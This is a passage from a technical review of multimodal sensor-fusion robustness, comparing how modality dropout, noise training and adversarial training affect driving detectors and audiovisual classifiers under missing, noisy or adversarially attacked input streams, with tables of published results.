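With no noise in training, this layer alone raised the worse single-source score from 47.41 to 61.97, about as much as TrainASN did for the averaging detector. The next table gives this score for each combination of fusion and training. "Moderate" cars include smaller and partly hidden ones. The detectors that concatenate (stack) features were trained on noise only in their later layers, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the others.

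| Fusion, damage and difficulty | Clean data only | TrainASN | TrainSSN | TrainSSNAlt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, noise, easy | 47.41 | 61.53 | 71.65 | 71.66 |
| Averaging, noise, moderate | 41.84 | 52.72 | 62.14 | 57.61 |
| Ensemble layer, noise, easy | 61.97 | 74.24 | 68.16 | 68.63 |
| Ensemble layer, noise, moderate | 53.95 | 58.25 | 60.39 | 55.48 |
| Concatenation, noise, easy | 31.23 | 68.21 | 64.39 | 44.25 |
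| Concatenation, noise, moderate | 30.27 | 54.50 | 55.12 | 37.23 |
| Ensemble layer, thinning, easy | 61.70 | 65.74 | 73.33 | 64.77 |
| Ensemble layer, thinning, moderate | 51.66 | 53.49 | 57.85 | 53.34 |

TrainSSN had the best score in all four moderate tests, but on easy cars TrainASN beat it by six points with the ensemble layer and by four with concatenation. The linear analysis doesn't predict TrainASN's advantage. In the linear model, the features are fixed and training only divides the weight between them. A deep network can also learn features that resist noise, and adding noise to both sensors' inputs at once may encourage that. TrainSSNAlt, which needs less computation than TrainSSN, was nearly as good with averaging but poor with concatenation.

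The paper's confidence intervals come from repeating each test five times with new noise, not from retraining the detectors, so differences of a few points may not be reliable. Each detector also faced the same kind and strength of damage in testing as in training. The experiments therefore show that a network can learn to tolerate damage it was trained on, but not that it will tolerate other kinds or strengths.

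### The cost on clean data

TrainSSN lowered the averaging detector's clean 3D score by less than half a point on easy and hard cars, but from 72.74 to 67.10 on moderate cars. The other two procedures lowered the moderate score by about as much. Kim and Ghosh are too generous in describing the detector's clean performance as preserved apart from a small decrease in one bird's-eye-view score.

Part of this loss may come from the scoring. At the time, KITTI averaged precision at only 11 levels of recall, so a detector that narrowly missed one level lost several points at once. This would explain why the moderate score fell so much while the hard score, which covers more difficult cars, barely moved.

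Clean scores fell more consistently with the ensemble layer. TrainSSN lowered them from 77.79 to 74.25 on easy cars and from 66.31 to 63.83 on hard ones, and TrainASN lowered the score on hard cars to 58.28.

### When a damaged stream is worse than none

A linear model, offered here as an illustration and not a published result, shows when noise should do more harm than a missing stream. Suppose two streams both carry a quantity *z* with variance 1, and the model estimates *z* as their weighted sum, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that add to one. Replacing stream 2 with zeros gives an expected squared error of *w*₂². Adding noise of variance σ² to stream 2 gives an error of *w*₂²σ². Noise is therefore worse than absence when σ² exceeds 1, the variance of the signal.

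A network that has learned to switch to stream 1 when it recognizes a placeholder makes no errors when stream 2 is missing, so any noise in stream 2 that fails to trigger the switch is worse than losing the stream. Modality dropout can therefore make a damaged stream more harmful than a missing one simply by removing the errors that a missing stream would cause.

In *Diversity through Bounded Agreement*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that partly damaged RFID (radio tag) data could lower a network's accuracy more than having no RFID data at all. The network recognizes 55 human actions from radar, Wi-Fi and RFID signals. At test time, they damaged one stream at a time by deleting features, adding Gaussian noise or removing stretches of the recording. They were testing a training penalty that spreads out the features within each stream and limits how far paired features from different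 streams can drift apart. The penalty reduced the harm from damaged RFID data. They show these results only in graphs, without numbers for the size of the effect.

The accuracy scores suggest why this happened with RFID. The network, X-Fi, was right 90.09 percent of the time with all three streams and 89.92 percent without RFID, so RFID added almost no accuracy that could be lost. In a second network, COMPASS, adding intact RFID data to radar and Wi-Fi lowered accuracy from 91.86 to 90.45 percent.

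Results differ when the stream carries a lot of information. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine training methods on videos of actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters. They trained each network on two of these groups and tested it on the third.

| Change at test time | Points of accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Wind noise in the sound | 0.77–4.22 (eight of nine methods) |
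| Sound missing | 0.32–3.20 |
| Picture out of focus | 7.97–12.82 |
| Picture missing | 36.50–43.93 |

A blurred picture was much better than none, because it still showed most of the action. Adding noise to the sound lowered performance about as much as removing it, and when the test videos showed humans, most methods did better with the sound removed. One of the nine methods, MBCD, already uses a form of modality dropout, but it too lost at least 36.5 points without the picture. The same study reports that adding random modality dropout reduces such losses.

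So a system that detects damage should not automatically discard the damaged stream. Discarding makes sense for a weak stream such as RFID, but it would have lowered the video networks' scores by about 25 to 35 points. Strong damage can make even a useful camera harmful, though, as when the driving detectors did worse with very dark images than with blank ones.

### Segmentation with missing and noisy sensors

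*Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures* (Liao, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of missing and noisy streams on networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The scenes come from DELIVER, a simulated driving dataset with color images, depth maps, lidar and an event camera, which records changes in brightness. All five networks were trained on complete, clean data. The noise affected all four streams at once. It combined Gaussian noise with random black and white pixels, except in the event data, which received only the random pixels.

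| Network | All clean | Color missing | Depth missing | Mild noise in all | Strong noise in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNeXt | 66.3 | 51.0 | 22.9 | 35.2 | 2.3 |
| GeminiFusion | 66.9 | 54.9 | 16.2 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| MAGIC | 66.1 | 58.4 | 42.8 | 24.0 | 4.0 |
| MAGIC++ | 67.3 | 58.3 | 41.2 | 33.1 | 8.7 |
| StitchFusion | 68.2 | 55.7 | 33.7 | 24.9 | 9.3 |

The scores are mIoU, as in the map segmentation tests. In four of the five networks, mild noise on all streams lowered the score more than the complete loss of depth, the most valuable stream. Because the noise affected every stream, this result doesn't isolate the effect of noise on a single stream.

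Of the five networks, MAGIC did best and CMNeXt second worst when results were averaged over all combinations of missing streams, but under mild noise CMNeXt did best and MAGIC second worst. Tolerance of missing streams was a poor guide to tolerance of noise in this comparison, though five networks are too few for a firm conclusion.

GeminiFusion nearly failed under the mildest noise. Liao and colleagues suspect that it exchanges so much information between streams that noise in one spreads to the others. They didn't test this explanation by changing the design, but it would fit the theory that interactions between streams before the final classifier can make a clean stream an unreliable backup.

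They also set part of each affected stream to zero at random. With only a quarter of the depth data blanked, MAGIC scored 44.0, hardly better than its 42.8 with no depth data. The other four lost between 18 and 23 points from the same damage. Scattered zeros in a depth map affect a network that has never seen them much as random noise does, because each zero looks like a false measurement.

### Networks trained on gaps and tested on noise

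The clearest test of whether modality dropout helps against noise would be to train the same network with and without it, then add to one stream a kind of noise that was not in the training data. ModDrop's pepper-noise test comes close to this, and modality dropout improved the score by less than a point.

Chumachenko and colleagues trained some emotion recognizers on zeros and others on random noise, but tested each only on the kind of missing input it had trained with. Their results do suggest that training on noise makes a recognizer less accurate when face and voice are both intact. Under that condition, eight of their nine fusion designs were less accurate after training with noise than after training with zeros and attenuated streams, and the average difference across all nine was 1.3 points.

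The clearest sign that the two kinds of tolerance can separate comes from *InfMasking* (2026), a method that hides random parts of each stream's features during training and encourages the fused result to stay similar. Tests covered two collections of opinion videos and two of memes, with noise in either the text or the visual stream at four strengths. Adding the method to a standard transformer improved accuracy in all 32 noisy conditions. But on one of the video collections, MOSI, removing the text completely reversed the advantage:

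| Condition of the text | Standard transformer | With InfMasking |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest noise | 66.0 | 71.7 |
| Strongest noise | 55.8 | 58.6 |
| Missing | 53.2 | 47.3 |

The same reversal occurred for text in one of the meme collections, but the method helped in the other six cases of complete removal. A network trained on partial information may have learned to use what remains of a damaged stream, which doesn't help when the entire stream is missing.

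Saeed, Nawaz and colleagues (2024), in *Modality Invariant Multimodal Learning to Handle Missing Modalities*, tested a network that should cope especially well with a missing stream. It passes pictures and text through the same layers, one stream at a time, and averages the two predictions. It classified Food-101 dishes with 94.6 percent accuracy using both streams and 82.0 percent without text. Adding Gaussian noise to the features of both streams lowered accuracy to 94.4 percent at a standard deviation of 0.1, 86.8 percent at 0.5 and 49.8 percent at 1.0. Training on single streams gave no special protection against strong noise, although the test left the network no clean stream to use.

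Better encoders for the individual streams help somewhat against noise. *MER-DG* (2026) describes a training penalty that improves each encoder individually, and tests it on EPIC-Kitchens with noise in the features of one stream. Strong noise in the video features lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 7.95 points and the improved network's by 6.55. The improved network was 5.1 points more accurate under this noise, but it was already 3.7 points more accurate on clean data.

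None of these experiments compares the same network trained with a missing stream, with noise in one stream, and with noise in all streams. Kim and Ghosh's work supports training with noise in one stream at a time over noise in all streams, with exceptions that depend on the fusion layer. The evidence against relying on training with missing streams is less direct, but it is consistent across several unrelated networks.

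### What random noise leaves untested

A poor score under random noise is evidence of vulnerability to attack, since an attacker can always send random noise, but a good score is much weaker evidence of robustness. A detector that withstands the camera noise Kim and Ghosh used could still fail against the attacks Yang and colleagues ran on cooking videos, even though the noise had a standard deviation of 191 gray levels, about 24 times the 8-level limit on those attacks.

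The earlier example of a model that adds up pixel values shows why that doesn't follow. A KITTI image has about 1.4 million color values, so independent noise of 191 levels typically shifts their sum by 191 × √1,400,000, or about 226,000. An attacker can shift the sum as far by changing each value by only 0.16 levels. Changing each value by the full 8 levels shifts the sum 50 times as far as the noise typically does.

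Repeating the noise test doesn't help, because random noise almost never produces a shift 50 times the typical size. A real detector is not a plain sum, so the ratio will differ, but random errors can still cancel out in it, whereas an attacker would choose errors that add up.

Noise training offers a template for a defense. If TrainSSN used a PGD perturbation of each sensor instead of random noise, it would become adversarial training against the worst single-stream attack. Kim and Ghosh gave the loss for this and analyzed it for a linear classifier, but left attacking their detector to future work.

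## Experiments that attack one or more streams

A network can get much better at working without a stream but hardly any better at resisting an attack on it, and the reverse also happens. The best evidence comes from a set of classifiers that one group tested both with a stream missing and with a stream attacked. A more direct experiment would attack two networks that differ only in whether they were trained with modality dropout, but this seems to be missing from the literature. In attacks on driving detectors, small changes to camera images can make the detector miss cars that the lidar records clearly.

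### Sound missing and sound attacked

In their 2024 paper on stream preference, Yang and colleagues trained classifiers in ten ways on Kinetics-Sounds, a dataset of about 22,000 ten-second clips of 31 kinds of human action, such as playing an instrument. Each classifier had one encoder for the sound and one for three frames of the video. The single-stream attacks used PGD to change one stream by at most 1.0 in the Euclidean norm. The table gives accuracy for six of the ten training methods. Random guessing would score about 3 percent.

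| Training | Both intact | Sound missing | Sound attacked | Video missing | Video attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint (ordinary) | 64.3 | 23.0 | 11.0 | 48.0 | 61.6 |
| Gradient blending | 70.4 | 43.0 | 15.7 | 48.3 | 65.6 |
| Mixup | 66.9 | 25.6 | 14.7 | 45.0 | 62.6 |
| Adversarial training | 65.6 | 26.2 | 36.9 | 48.2 | 63.2 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 59.1 | 32.7 | 56.0 | 68.2 |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 76.2 | 62.6 | 46.4 | 54.7 | 69.8 |

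Gradient blending adds a separate loss for each stream, so each encoder has to learn to predict on its own, much as in modality dropout. When the sound is missing, it raises accuracy by 20 points over joint training. Under attack, it gains less than 5 points, no more than on intact clips. Adversarial training adds only 3 points when the sound is missing, but 26 when the sound is attacked.

Across the seven training methods other than the group's own, CRMT, the correlation between accuracy with sound missing and accuracy with sound attacked is about −0.09. Seven is a small sample, but a strong link should have been visible. Including the three versions of CRMT raises the correlation to 0.63, because they do well on both measures.

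Whether losing a stream is worse than having it attacked also varies from row to row. For the ordinary classifier, attacked sound is worse than no sound (11.0 against 23.0). After adversarial training, attacked sound is better than none (36.9 against 26.2), presumably because the attack is small and the classifier can still use most of the recording. The classifiers rely less on video. Attacking it lowers the ordinary classifier's score by under 3 points, while removing it lowers the score by 16.

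Both streams had the same numerical budget, but they contain different numbers of values on different scales, so a change of 1.0 may disturb one more than the other. This complicates comparisons between sound and video, but doesn't affect comparisons between kinds of training within a column.

### A method that improves both

CRMT stands for "certifiable robust multi-modal training". It neither drops streams nor, in its basic form, trains on attacks. It works on the quantities in the margin bound from the theory section, in two steps:

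1. Train with an extra loss that widens the margin of whichever stream separates the classes poorly.
2. Freeze the encoders and classifiers, and adjust only how much each stream counts, so as to raise the smallest attack that could succeed according to the bound.

On Kinetics-Sounds this raised accuracy by 36 points with the sound missing and by 22 points with the sound attacked. So a method that strengthens the neglected stream can improve tolerance of both missing and attacked input. But attacking the sound still lowered the improved classifier's accuracy by 43 points, compared with 17 points for removing the sound altogether.

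The size of the benefit depends on the network. Yang and colleagues also applied CRMT to a network whose streams exchange features partway through. It raised accuracy from 20.3 to 31.7 percent when the sound was missing, but only from 32.1 to 33.6 percent under an attack on both streams.

Better-trained streams do not necessarily make a network safer, as results on UCF101 show. In this set of action videos, the two streams are still images and optical flow (a record of how each pixel moves). Compared with joint training, gradient blending raised accuracy on clean clips from 74.2 to 78.4 percent but lowered it under PGD from 43.1 to 20.5 percent. CRMT reached 78.9 percent on clean clips, but its 43.3 percent under attack was practically the same as with joint training. The attack changed both streams at once, so we can't tell from these figures which of them was the weak point. On VGGSound,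 a larger set of videos with sound, gradient blending raised accuracy under attack from 5.6 to 17.4 percent.

Another of their tests, on the Food-101 dataset, is relevant to how a system should handle a suspect stream. The classifier in this test depends almost entirely on text. It was right 78.3 percent of the time with the picture missing and 72.8 percent with the picture attacked, so an attacked picture was worse than none. The same was true with CRMT, where the figures were 77.8 and 73.1 percent.

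Robustness to random noise again poorly predicted robustness to attack. With Gaussian noise in both streams of Kinetics-Sounds, joint training scored 52.5 percent and adversarial training scored 52.4 percent. Under a PGD attack on both streams, they scored 26.8 and 50.7 percent, respectively.

### UME-MMA under attack

None of the classifiers described so far was trained with missing streams. Yang and colleagues tested one that was, UME-MMA, which drops streams in its last stage of training. They also built a version of the method that Ma and colleagues used on films and dishes, with a separate loss for each stream and another for both together. The attack in this table changes both streams together, by at most 0.5. The last two columns give the share of clean accuracy that remains.

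| Training | Both intact | Sound missing | Both attacked | Kept without sound | Kept under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint (ordinary) | 64.3 | 23.0 | 26.8 | 36% | 42% |
| UME-MMA | 70.0 | 46.7 | 31.3 | 67% | 45% |
| Separate losses | 66.7 | 29.9 | 34.5 | 45% | 52% |
| Gradient blending | 70.4 | 43.0 | 34.4 | 61% | 49% |
| Adversarial training | 65.6 | 26.2 | 50.7 | 40% | 77% |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 59.1 | 46.8 | 78% | 62% |

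UME-MMA doubled accuracy with the sound missing. Under attack it was 4.5 points more accurate than joint training, but it was also 5.7 points more accurate on clean clips, so most or all of the gain under attack could come from its being a better classifier in general. Adversarial training was 19 points more accurate than UME-MMA under attack but 20 points less accurate with the sound missing. The separate losses were also less accurate than UME-MMA without sound, by 17 points, and more accurate under attack, by 3 points.

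This is the closest result to a direct answer, but UME-MMA differs from joint training in three ways: it drops streams, trains its encoders differently, and combines their outputs differently. Any of these could explain the difference in either column. The published results also include no attack on the sound alone, so it is unknown whether UME-MMA made the preferred stream a less attractive target.

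The stream a network relies on most varies between laboratories. In Li and colleagues' tests on Kinetics-Sounds, the ordinary network scored 57.5 percent on video alone and 17.1 percent on sound alone, whereas here it scored 23.0 percent on video alone and 48.0 percent on sound alone. This reliance evidently depends on the encoders and the training as well as the data, so an attack that does serious damage to one laboratory's version might do little to another's.

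### The comparison that is missing

A clean test would train the same network twice, once with modality dropout and once without, for the same number of steps, then attack each stream of both networks at several budgets. No such experiment seems to have been published for lidar-camera detectors. One may exist for color-thermal detectors or audiovisual speech, but none has turned up.

Hwang and colleagues did make this comparison for random noise. They added Gaussian noise of varying strength to the camera images of CramNet, their camera-radar detector, and the version trained with sensor dropout scored 2 to 10 points higher in average precision than the version trained without it. This benefit is much larger than ModDrop's with pepper noise, and it is good evidence that sensor dropout can help against a disturbance absent from training. It doesn't show whether sensor dropout would still help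 if an attacker chose the noise.

*MultiCorrupt* (2024) provides similar evidence for more varied damage. It benchmarked camera-lidar detectors under faults such as misaligned sensors and missing lidar beams, ranked CMT first, and attributed this partly to CMT's training with missing sensors. CMT also differs from its rivals in architecture, so this evidence is weaker than the CramNet result. An obvious next experiment would be to attack Yan and colleagues' two versions of CMT, one trained with masking and one without, since both have already been tested with missing sensors.

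### Camera attacks on driving detectors

Researchers have mostly attacked detectors that nobody describes as trained with modality dropout. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six camera-lidar detectors and one camera-only detector, BEVFormer, through the camera images alone. They chose the six for their high rankings and public code, and used the best-performing version of each. The six do not include CMT, UniBEV or MetaBEV, the detectors whose training with missing sensors is best documented.

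The attack uses a printed-looking patch whose pattern the researchers optimized to lower the detector's confidence. They placed it either on an object, where it was meant to hide that object, or on the road, where it was meant to hide whatever stood nearby. They did not alter the lidar data in either case.

| Detector | Confidence in the target, before and after | mAP with a patch on the road, before and after |
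|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 → 0.070 | 0.758 → 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 → 0.110 | 0.807 → 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.894 → 0.189 | 0.850 → 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 → 0.177 | 0.724 → 0.716 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 0.714 → 0.219 | 0.886 → 0.553 |
| BEVFusion (Peking University) | 0.712 → 0.168 | 0.824 → 0.353 |
| BEVFormer, cameras only | 0.955 → 0.095 | 0.519 → 0.514 |

A patch on the object worked against every detector. Lidar helped only a little. Confidence fell by 79 percent on average in the fusion detectors and by 90 percent in the camera-only BEVFormer. The road patch worked only against the two BEVFusion detectors, in which almost any part of the image could affect the detection of objects elsewhere.

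These results are striking because the cameras contribute so little to accuracy. Cheng and colleagues list an mAP of 69.9 for DeepInteraction with both sensors and 69.2 for a version trained on lidar alone. By that measure the cameras add 0.7 points, yet changing part of one image removed 83 percent of the detector's confidence in an object. Similarly, a BEVFusion detector kept about 90 percent of its mAP in the tests with blank cameras described earlier, but the two versions here kept 62 and 43 percent of theirs with the road patch. The scenes and scoring differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

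A one-line calculation explains how this can happen. Suppose a fused feature *c*ᵢ is a weighted sum of image features and lidar features, and the attacker shifts one image feature by Δ. The fused feature becomes

$$c_i' = c_i + w_i\,\Delta$$

where *w*ᵢ is the weight on that image feature. The clean lidar features are still in the sum, but nothing in it limits Δ. A camera that normally adds little can therefore still swamp the lidar, if the attacker can push its features far outside their usual range. Blanking the camera never produces such features, and so a missing-stream test doesn't reveal the problem.

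The team also photographed three volunteers crossing a closed road, with and without a printed patch, and inserted the photographs into recorded driving data whose lidar showed pedestrians in similar positions. The patch lowered average confidence from 0.672 to 0.217. This test is more realistic than altering pixels in software, but less realistic than an attack on a moving car.

*AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a traffic cone that misleads both sensors and stays consistent over time. Consistency matters because current detectors combine several past scans or frames, so an object hidden in only the latest one may still show up in the rest. The paper reports that the attack effectively hid the cone from BEVFusion, DeepInteraction and BEVFormer, all of which Cheng and colleagues had already attacked.

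### A detector that tolerates the wrong image

*Sensor Adversarial Traits* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2021) attacked AVOD, the camera-lidar detector that Kim and Ghosh had tested with random noise. The attacks changed only the image, either to hide a real object or to make the detector report one that wasn't there. Across 3,000 KITTI scenes with 10,920 detected vehicles, the hiding attack succeeded on 94 percent of the vehicles, and the attack that added false vehicles succeeded 89 percent of the time.

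Reliance on the camera may not fully explain this result, because AVOD tolerated images that didn't match the lidar at all. Park and colleagues took 600 scenes and paired the image from each with the lidar from each of the others, which gave 360,000 combinations. AVOD still placed 91 percent of the boxes correctly according to the lidar, although the image showed a different street. So it could largely disregard an image from the wrong scene, but not the right image slightly altered by an attack. For this detector, swapping in another example's stream was a far milder test than an attack, although the theory section suggested it would be a severe one.

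Another experiment used a single patch meant to hide any vehicle it was placed on. The patch hid 64 percent of vehicles, while patches of random noise in the same positions hid none.

The comparison of defenses is the most useful part for studying modality dropout. It includes TrainSSN, Kim and Ghosh's method of training with random noise in one sensor at a time. TrainSSN is the closest published substitute for modality dropout in an attack test, because it also prepares the network for one bad sensor without training it on attacks.

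| Training of AVOD | Objects hidden | Objects invented |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 89% |
| Images with fog, snow and other distortions | 92% | 85% |
| Random noise in one sensor at a time | 87% | 81% |
| The same, with the latent ensemble layer | 80% | 39% |
| Adversarial training | 63% | 51% |

Training with noise in one sensor reduced the hiding attack's success by 7 points, while adversarial training reduced it by 31. With Kim and Ghosh's fusion layer added, noise training protected better than adversarial training against attacks that create false objects, which suggests that how a network combines its streams can matter as much as what it trains on. The three stronger defenses all lowered accuracy on clean data.

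The attack tries to keep its changes small but has no fixed limit on their size, and Park and colleagues don't report how large a change each defense required when they compare defenses. These percentages therefore don't show whether a defense forced the attacker to make much more visible changes. Park and colleagues trained AVOD to match its published accuracy and don't mention dropping a sensor, so their results don't show what effect dropping one would have had.

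### Attacks on lidar, and on both sensors

A clean camera image can protect a detector against an attack on its lidar. *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (2021) added a computer-generated adversarial object to cars in recorded driving scenes and counted how many of those cars two detectors then missed. One detector, EPNet, fuses features from the two sensors. The other is a cascade, which uses the image to select where to search in the lidar data.

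| What the object changed | EPNet | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary sphere, not optimized | 5.5% | 24.4% |
| Optimized shape (lidar only) | 5.9% | 34.2% |
| Optimized shape and appearance (both) | 63.2% | 55.6% |

Against EPNet, an object with an optimized shape worked almost no better than a plain sphere. PointRCNN, a similar detector that uses only lidar, had missed 32.3 percent of cars in an earlier attack, so the camera seems to have helped EPNet. Once the attacker could also alter the object's appearance, the camera stopped helping, and EPNet did worse than the cascade.

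This protection is not general. The 2026 survey *Safety in Embodied AI* describes a 2022 attack that sent false laser signals to the sensor and compromised all eight detectors tested, including ones that also used cameras. The attackers needed no access to the detectors' internals.

Ordinary training practices can contribute to such weaknesses. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that add or remove lidar points, traces the vulnerability of modern detectors to object database sampling, a standard augmentation that pastes the points of recorded objects into other scenes to improve clean accuracy. Modality dropout is also an augmentation, so researchers have reason to test it under attack before assuming it does no harm.

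### When defending one sensor weakens the other

If modality dropout isn't enough, the natural alternative is to train on attacks, though this is not straightforward for networks with several streams. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built detectors that combine a camera image with a depth map made from lidar, and trained them on attacks against the camera, the lidar or both. They tested on 202 frames from the Waymo driving dataset and repeated the work on KITTI. The only input augmentation they name is Mosaic, which joins several training images into one, so they apparently didn't train these detectors with a sensor missing either.

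Before any adversarial training, the fusion detectors resisted single-sensor attacks better than detectors with that sensor alone. Early fusion held up better than late fusion when the attack covered the whole image. (The 2022 study of single-source adversaries, by Yang and colleagues, disagrees in part: it found that a model with three streams doesn't necessarily beat a single-stream model when the same stream is under attack.)

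Training on attacks against the camera then had three effects on early fusion:

- Accuracy on clean data fell from 0.361 to 0.200 mAP when the training attacks covered the whole image.
- Resistance to camera attacks mostly got worse, except against attacks so strong that every detector failed.
- Resistance to lidar attacks fell sharply.

Training on lidar attacks was less damaging. It made early fusion more resistant to attacks on the full lidar scan but usually weakened resistance to camera attacks.

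Kim and Ghosh's linear model may explain why defending one sensor could expose the other. Both sensors carry some of the same information, and the easiest way to resist attacks on the camera is to take that information from the lidar. An attack on the lidar then changes the output more. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how the detectors' reliance on each sensor changed, so this is only a plausible explanation. Part of the loss must also come from reduced clean accuracy, since a detector that has lost almost half of it starts from a lower score under every attack.

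Training on both sensors at once avoided the worst of this but brought only slight gains, and even those were not universal. Limiting the training attacks to the areas around cars worked better than letting them cover the whole input. The clean scores on KITTI show the same order. (AVOD's scores are for cars only.)

| Attacks used in training | Early fusion | Late fusion | AVOD |
|---|---|---|---|
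| None | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.744 |
| Camera, whole image | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.685 |
| Camera, around cars | 0.441 | 0.422 | 0.709 |
| Lidar, whole scan | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.653 |
| Lidar, around cars | 0.412 | 0.417 | 0.699 |
| Both, whole input | 0.424 | 0.405 | 0.672 |
| Both, around cars | 0.446 | 0.428 | 0.713 |

The team trained for 25 passes through the data, using a fast method that computes each attack in a single step. A stronger attack in training might have given a stronger defense, so the result doesn't show that adversarial training fails for sensor fusion. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021), by a different group, reports much better results from training a detector against one adversarial object that was updated throughout training. The attack's success rate fell from 49.8 to 15.0 percent, while average precision fell by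 0.5 percent. That attack was also confined to an object in the scene, which fits the finding that limited attacks work better for training. The 15 percent was measured on attacks of a kind the detector had trained on.

### Some streams are easier to attack than others

An equal attack budget is hard to define for streams as different as sound and video, or camera and lidar. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by attacking the features that the encoders produce instead of the raw data, and by limiting the change to a fixed fraction λ of the features' size. The paper tests the transformer HighMMT on CMU-MOSEI, a collection of opinion videos with picture, text and sound. Under identical attacks on one stream at a time, the video features were the most vulnerable.

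To a first approximation, an attack that spends a share *w*ₘ of its budget on stream *m* raises the loss by

$$\Delta L \approx \lambda \sum_m w_m\, \|\nabla_{x_m} L\|\, \|x_m\|$$

A stream is vulnerable if its features are large and the loss changes steeply with them. The gradient of the loss with respect to the features plays the same role as sensitivity in the margin bound. Unlike modality dropout, the group's defense, VARMAT, adds the gradient norms of all the streams to the training loss, so the steepest stream contributes most to the penalty.

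The table shows the share of CMU-MOSEI examples that the network classified correctly both before and after a PGD attack on all streams.

| Training | Clean accuracy | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.9 | 22.9 | 0.0 |
| Fast adversarial training | 78.8 | 71.5 | 55.8 |
| The same, with VARMAT | 79.2 | 75.2 | 68.5 |

Zhang and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the video features alone, since those were the weak point. This protected less well than adversarial training on all the streams with three of the four training algorithms they used, and slightly better with the fourth. Penalizing only the weakest stream's gradient was also worse than penalizing the gradients of all the streams. So defending only the stream that looks weakest isn't a good idea, which agrees with the 2020 results for cameras and lidar.

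Protecting a network against attacks on its features does not necessarily protect it against attacks on the raw input. When the group attacked the input at λ = 0.1, the network in the last row of the table kept only 9.6 percent, while VARMAT combined with a different training algorithm kept 53.7 percent. The two had scored within 3 points of each other when the group attacked the features.

The weakest stream depends on the system. In *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025), three large models that map many kinds of data into one shared space were accurate on clean images but did poorly on attacked ones, and robustness differed considerably between types of data. Radar disturbances had little effect on camera-radar detectors. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the detectors depending mainly on the dense camera features, and to their filtering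 and weighting the sparse radar points before using them. Color and infrared streams were about equally weak in *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* (2020), where increasing the budget of a PGD attack lowered the overlap score from 52.8 to 36.9 percent for attacks on the color image and from 55.2 to 40.6 percent for attacks on the infrared image.

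*Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning* (2021) describes attacks that break the association a model has learned between its input streams. In the worst case, the attack succeeded every time by changing 1.16 percent of the input, and ordinary adversarial training was not a sufficient defense. Modality dropout trains a network to predict from each stream separately, which might make it less dependent on that association, but no one has yet tried the attack on a network trained this way.

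## Recognizing an attacked stream and leaving it out

Modality dropout shows little sign of protecting a network that keeps using an attacked stream. It could be more useful in a system that recognizes the attacked stream and removes it, because dropout trains the network to work with a stream missing.

A defense of this kind must first detect whether a stream is under attack, and which one, and then predict from the others. Modality dropout trains a network for the second step. It doesn't teach the network to spot a stream that looks normal but is wrong, because the streams it removes in training are plainly blank.

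### Finding the odd one out

In their 2021 study of single-source adversaries, Yang and colleagues tested both steps together on three tasks with three streams each. Two are the KITTI and EPIC-Kitchens tasks described earlier. The third uses video, sound and words to judge whether comments in CMU-MOSI, a set of filmed movie reviews, are positive or negative.

The defense starts from a network trained on clean data and replaces its fusion layer:

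1. An "odd-one-out" network compares the features of the three streams. It outputs four probabilities, one for an attack on each stream and one for no attack.
2. Four small fusion networks combine the features. One uses all three streams, and each of the others leaves out a different stream.
3. The defense averages the four results, using the probabilities *o* as weights:

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{4} o_i\, e_i$$

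Here *e*ᵢ is the output of fusion network *i*. If the detector is certain that the camera is under attack, only the fusion network that excludes the camera contributes to the result.

In training, Yang and colleagues attack each stream in turn. The detector learns to identify the attacked stream, and the fusion networks learn to predict correctly despite the attack. The encoders stay frozen, so on KITTI only about 3 percent of the weights change. Three of the fusion networks each have no input for one stream, so they can work without that stream, as they could after modality dropout, though the method doesn't use it.

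The test attacks use full knowledge of the defense. Except on text, they are ten-step PGD attacks with gradients computed through the detector, so they can fool the detector and the fusion networks at the same time. The KITTI scores below are average precision for cars of medium difficulty, and the others are accuracy in percent.

| Attacked stream | Standard fusion | With odd-one-out defense | Network that never receives the stream | Detection rate (%) |
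|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, color image | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 | 93.5 |
| KITTI, lidar depth | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 | 98.2 |
| KITTI, stereo depth | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 | 98.0 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, pictures | 0.0 | 16.8 | 21.9 | 73.4 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, motion | 0.0 | 22.1 | 23.8 | 88.6 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, sound | 0.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 | 84.7 |
| CMU-MOSI, video | 51.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 | 91.2 |
| CMU-MOSI, sound | 56.9 | 73.2 | 78.6 | 95.3 |
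| CMU-MOSI, words | 39.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 | 86.4 |

Standard fusion nearly always failed on the first two tasks, even though two of its three streams were clean. The defense recovered most of the loss. On clean data, the defense scored 90.6 on KITTI cars and standard fusion scored 93.5, a difference within the variation between data splits. The defense did slightly better on the other two tasks.

The scores of networks that never receive the attacked stream show how much perfect detection would help. It would add about 5 points on KITTI cars when the color image is attacked, and about 5 on EPIC-Kitchens when the pictures are attacked. The remaining gap to the clean score comes from losing the stream, so no detector can close it.

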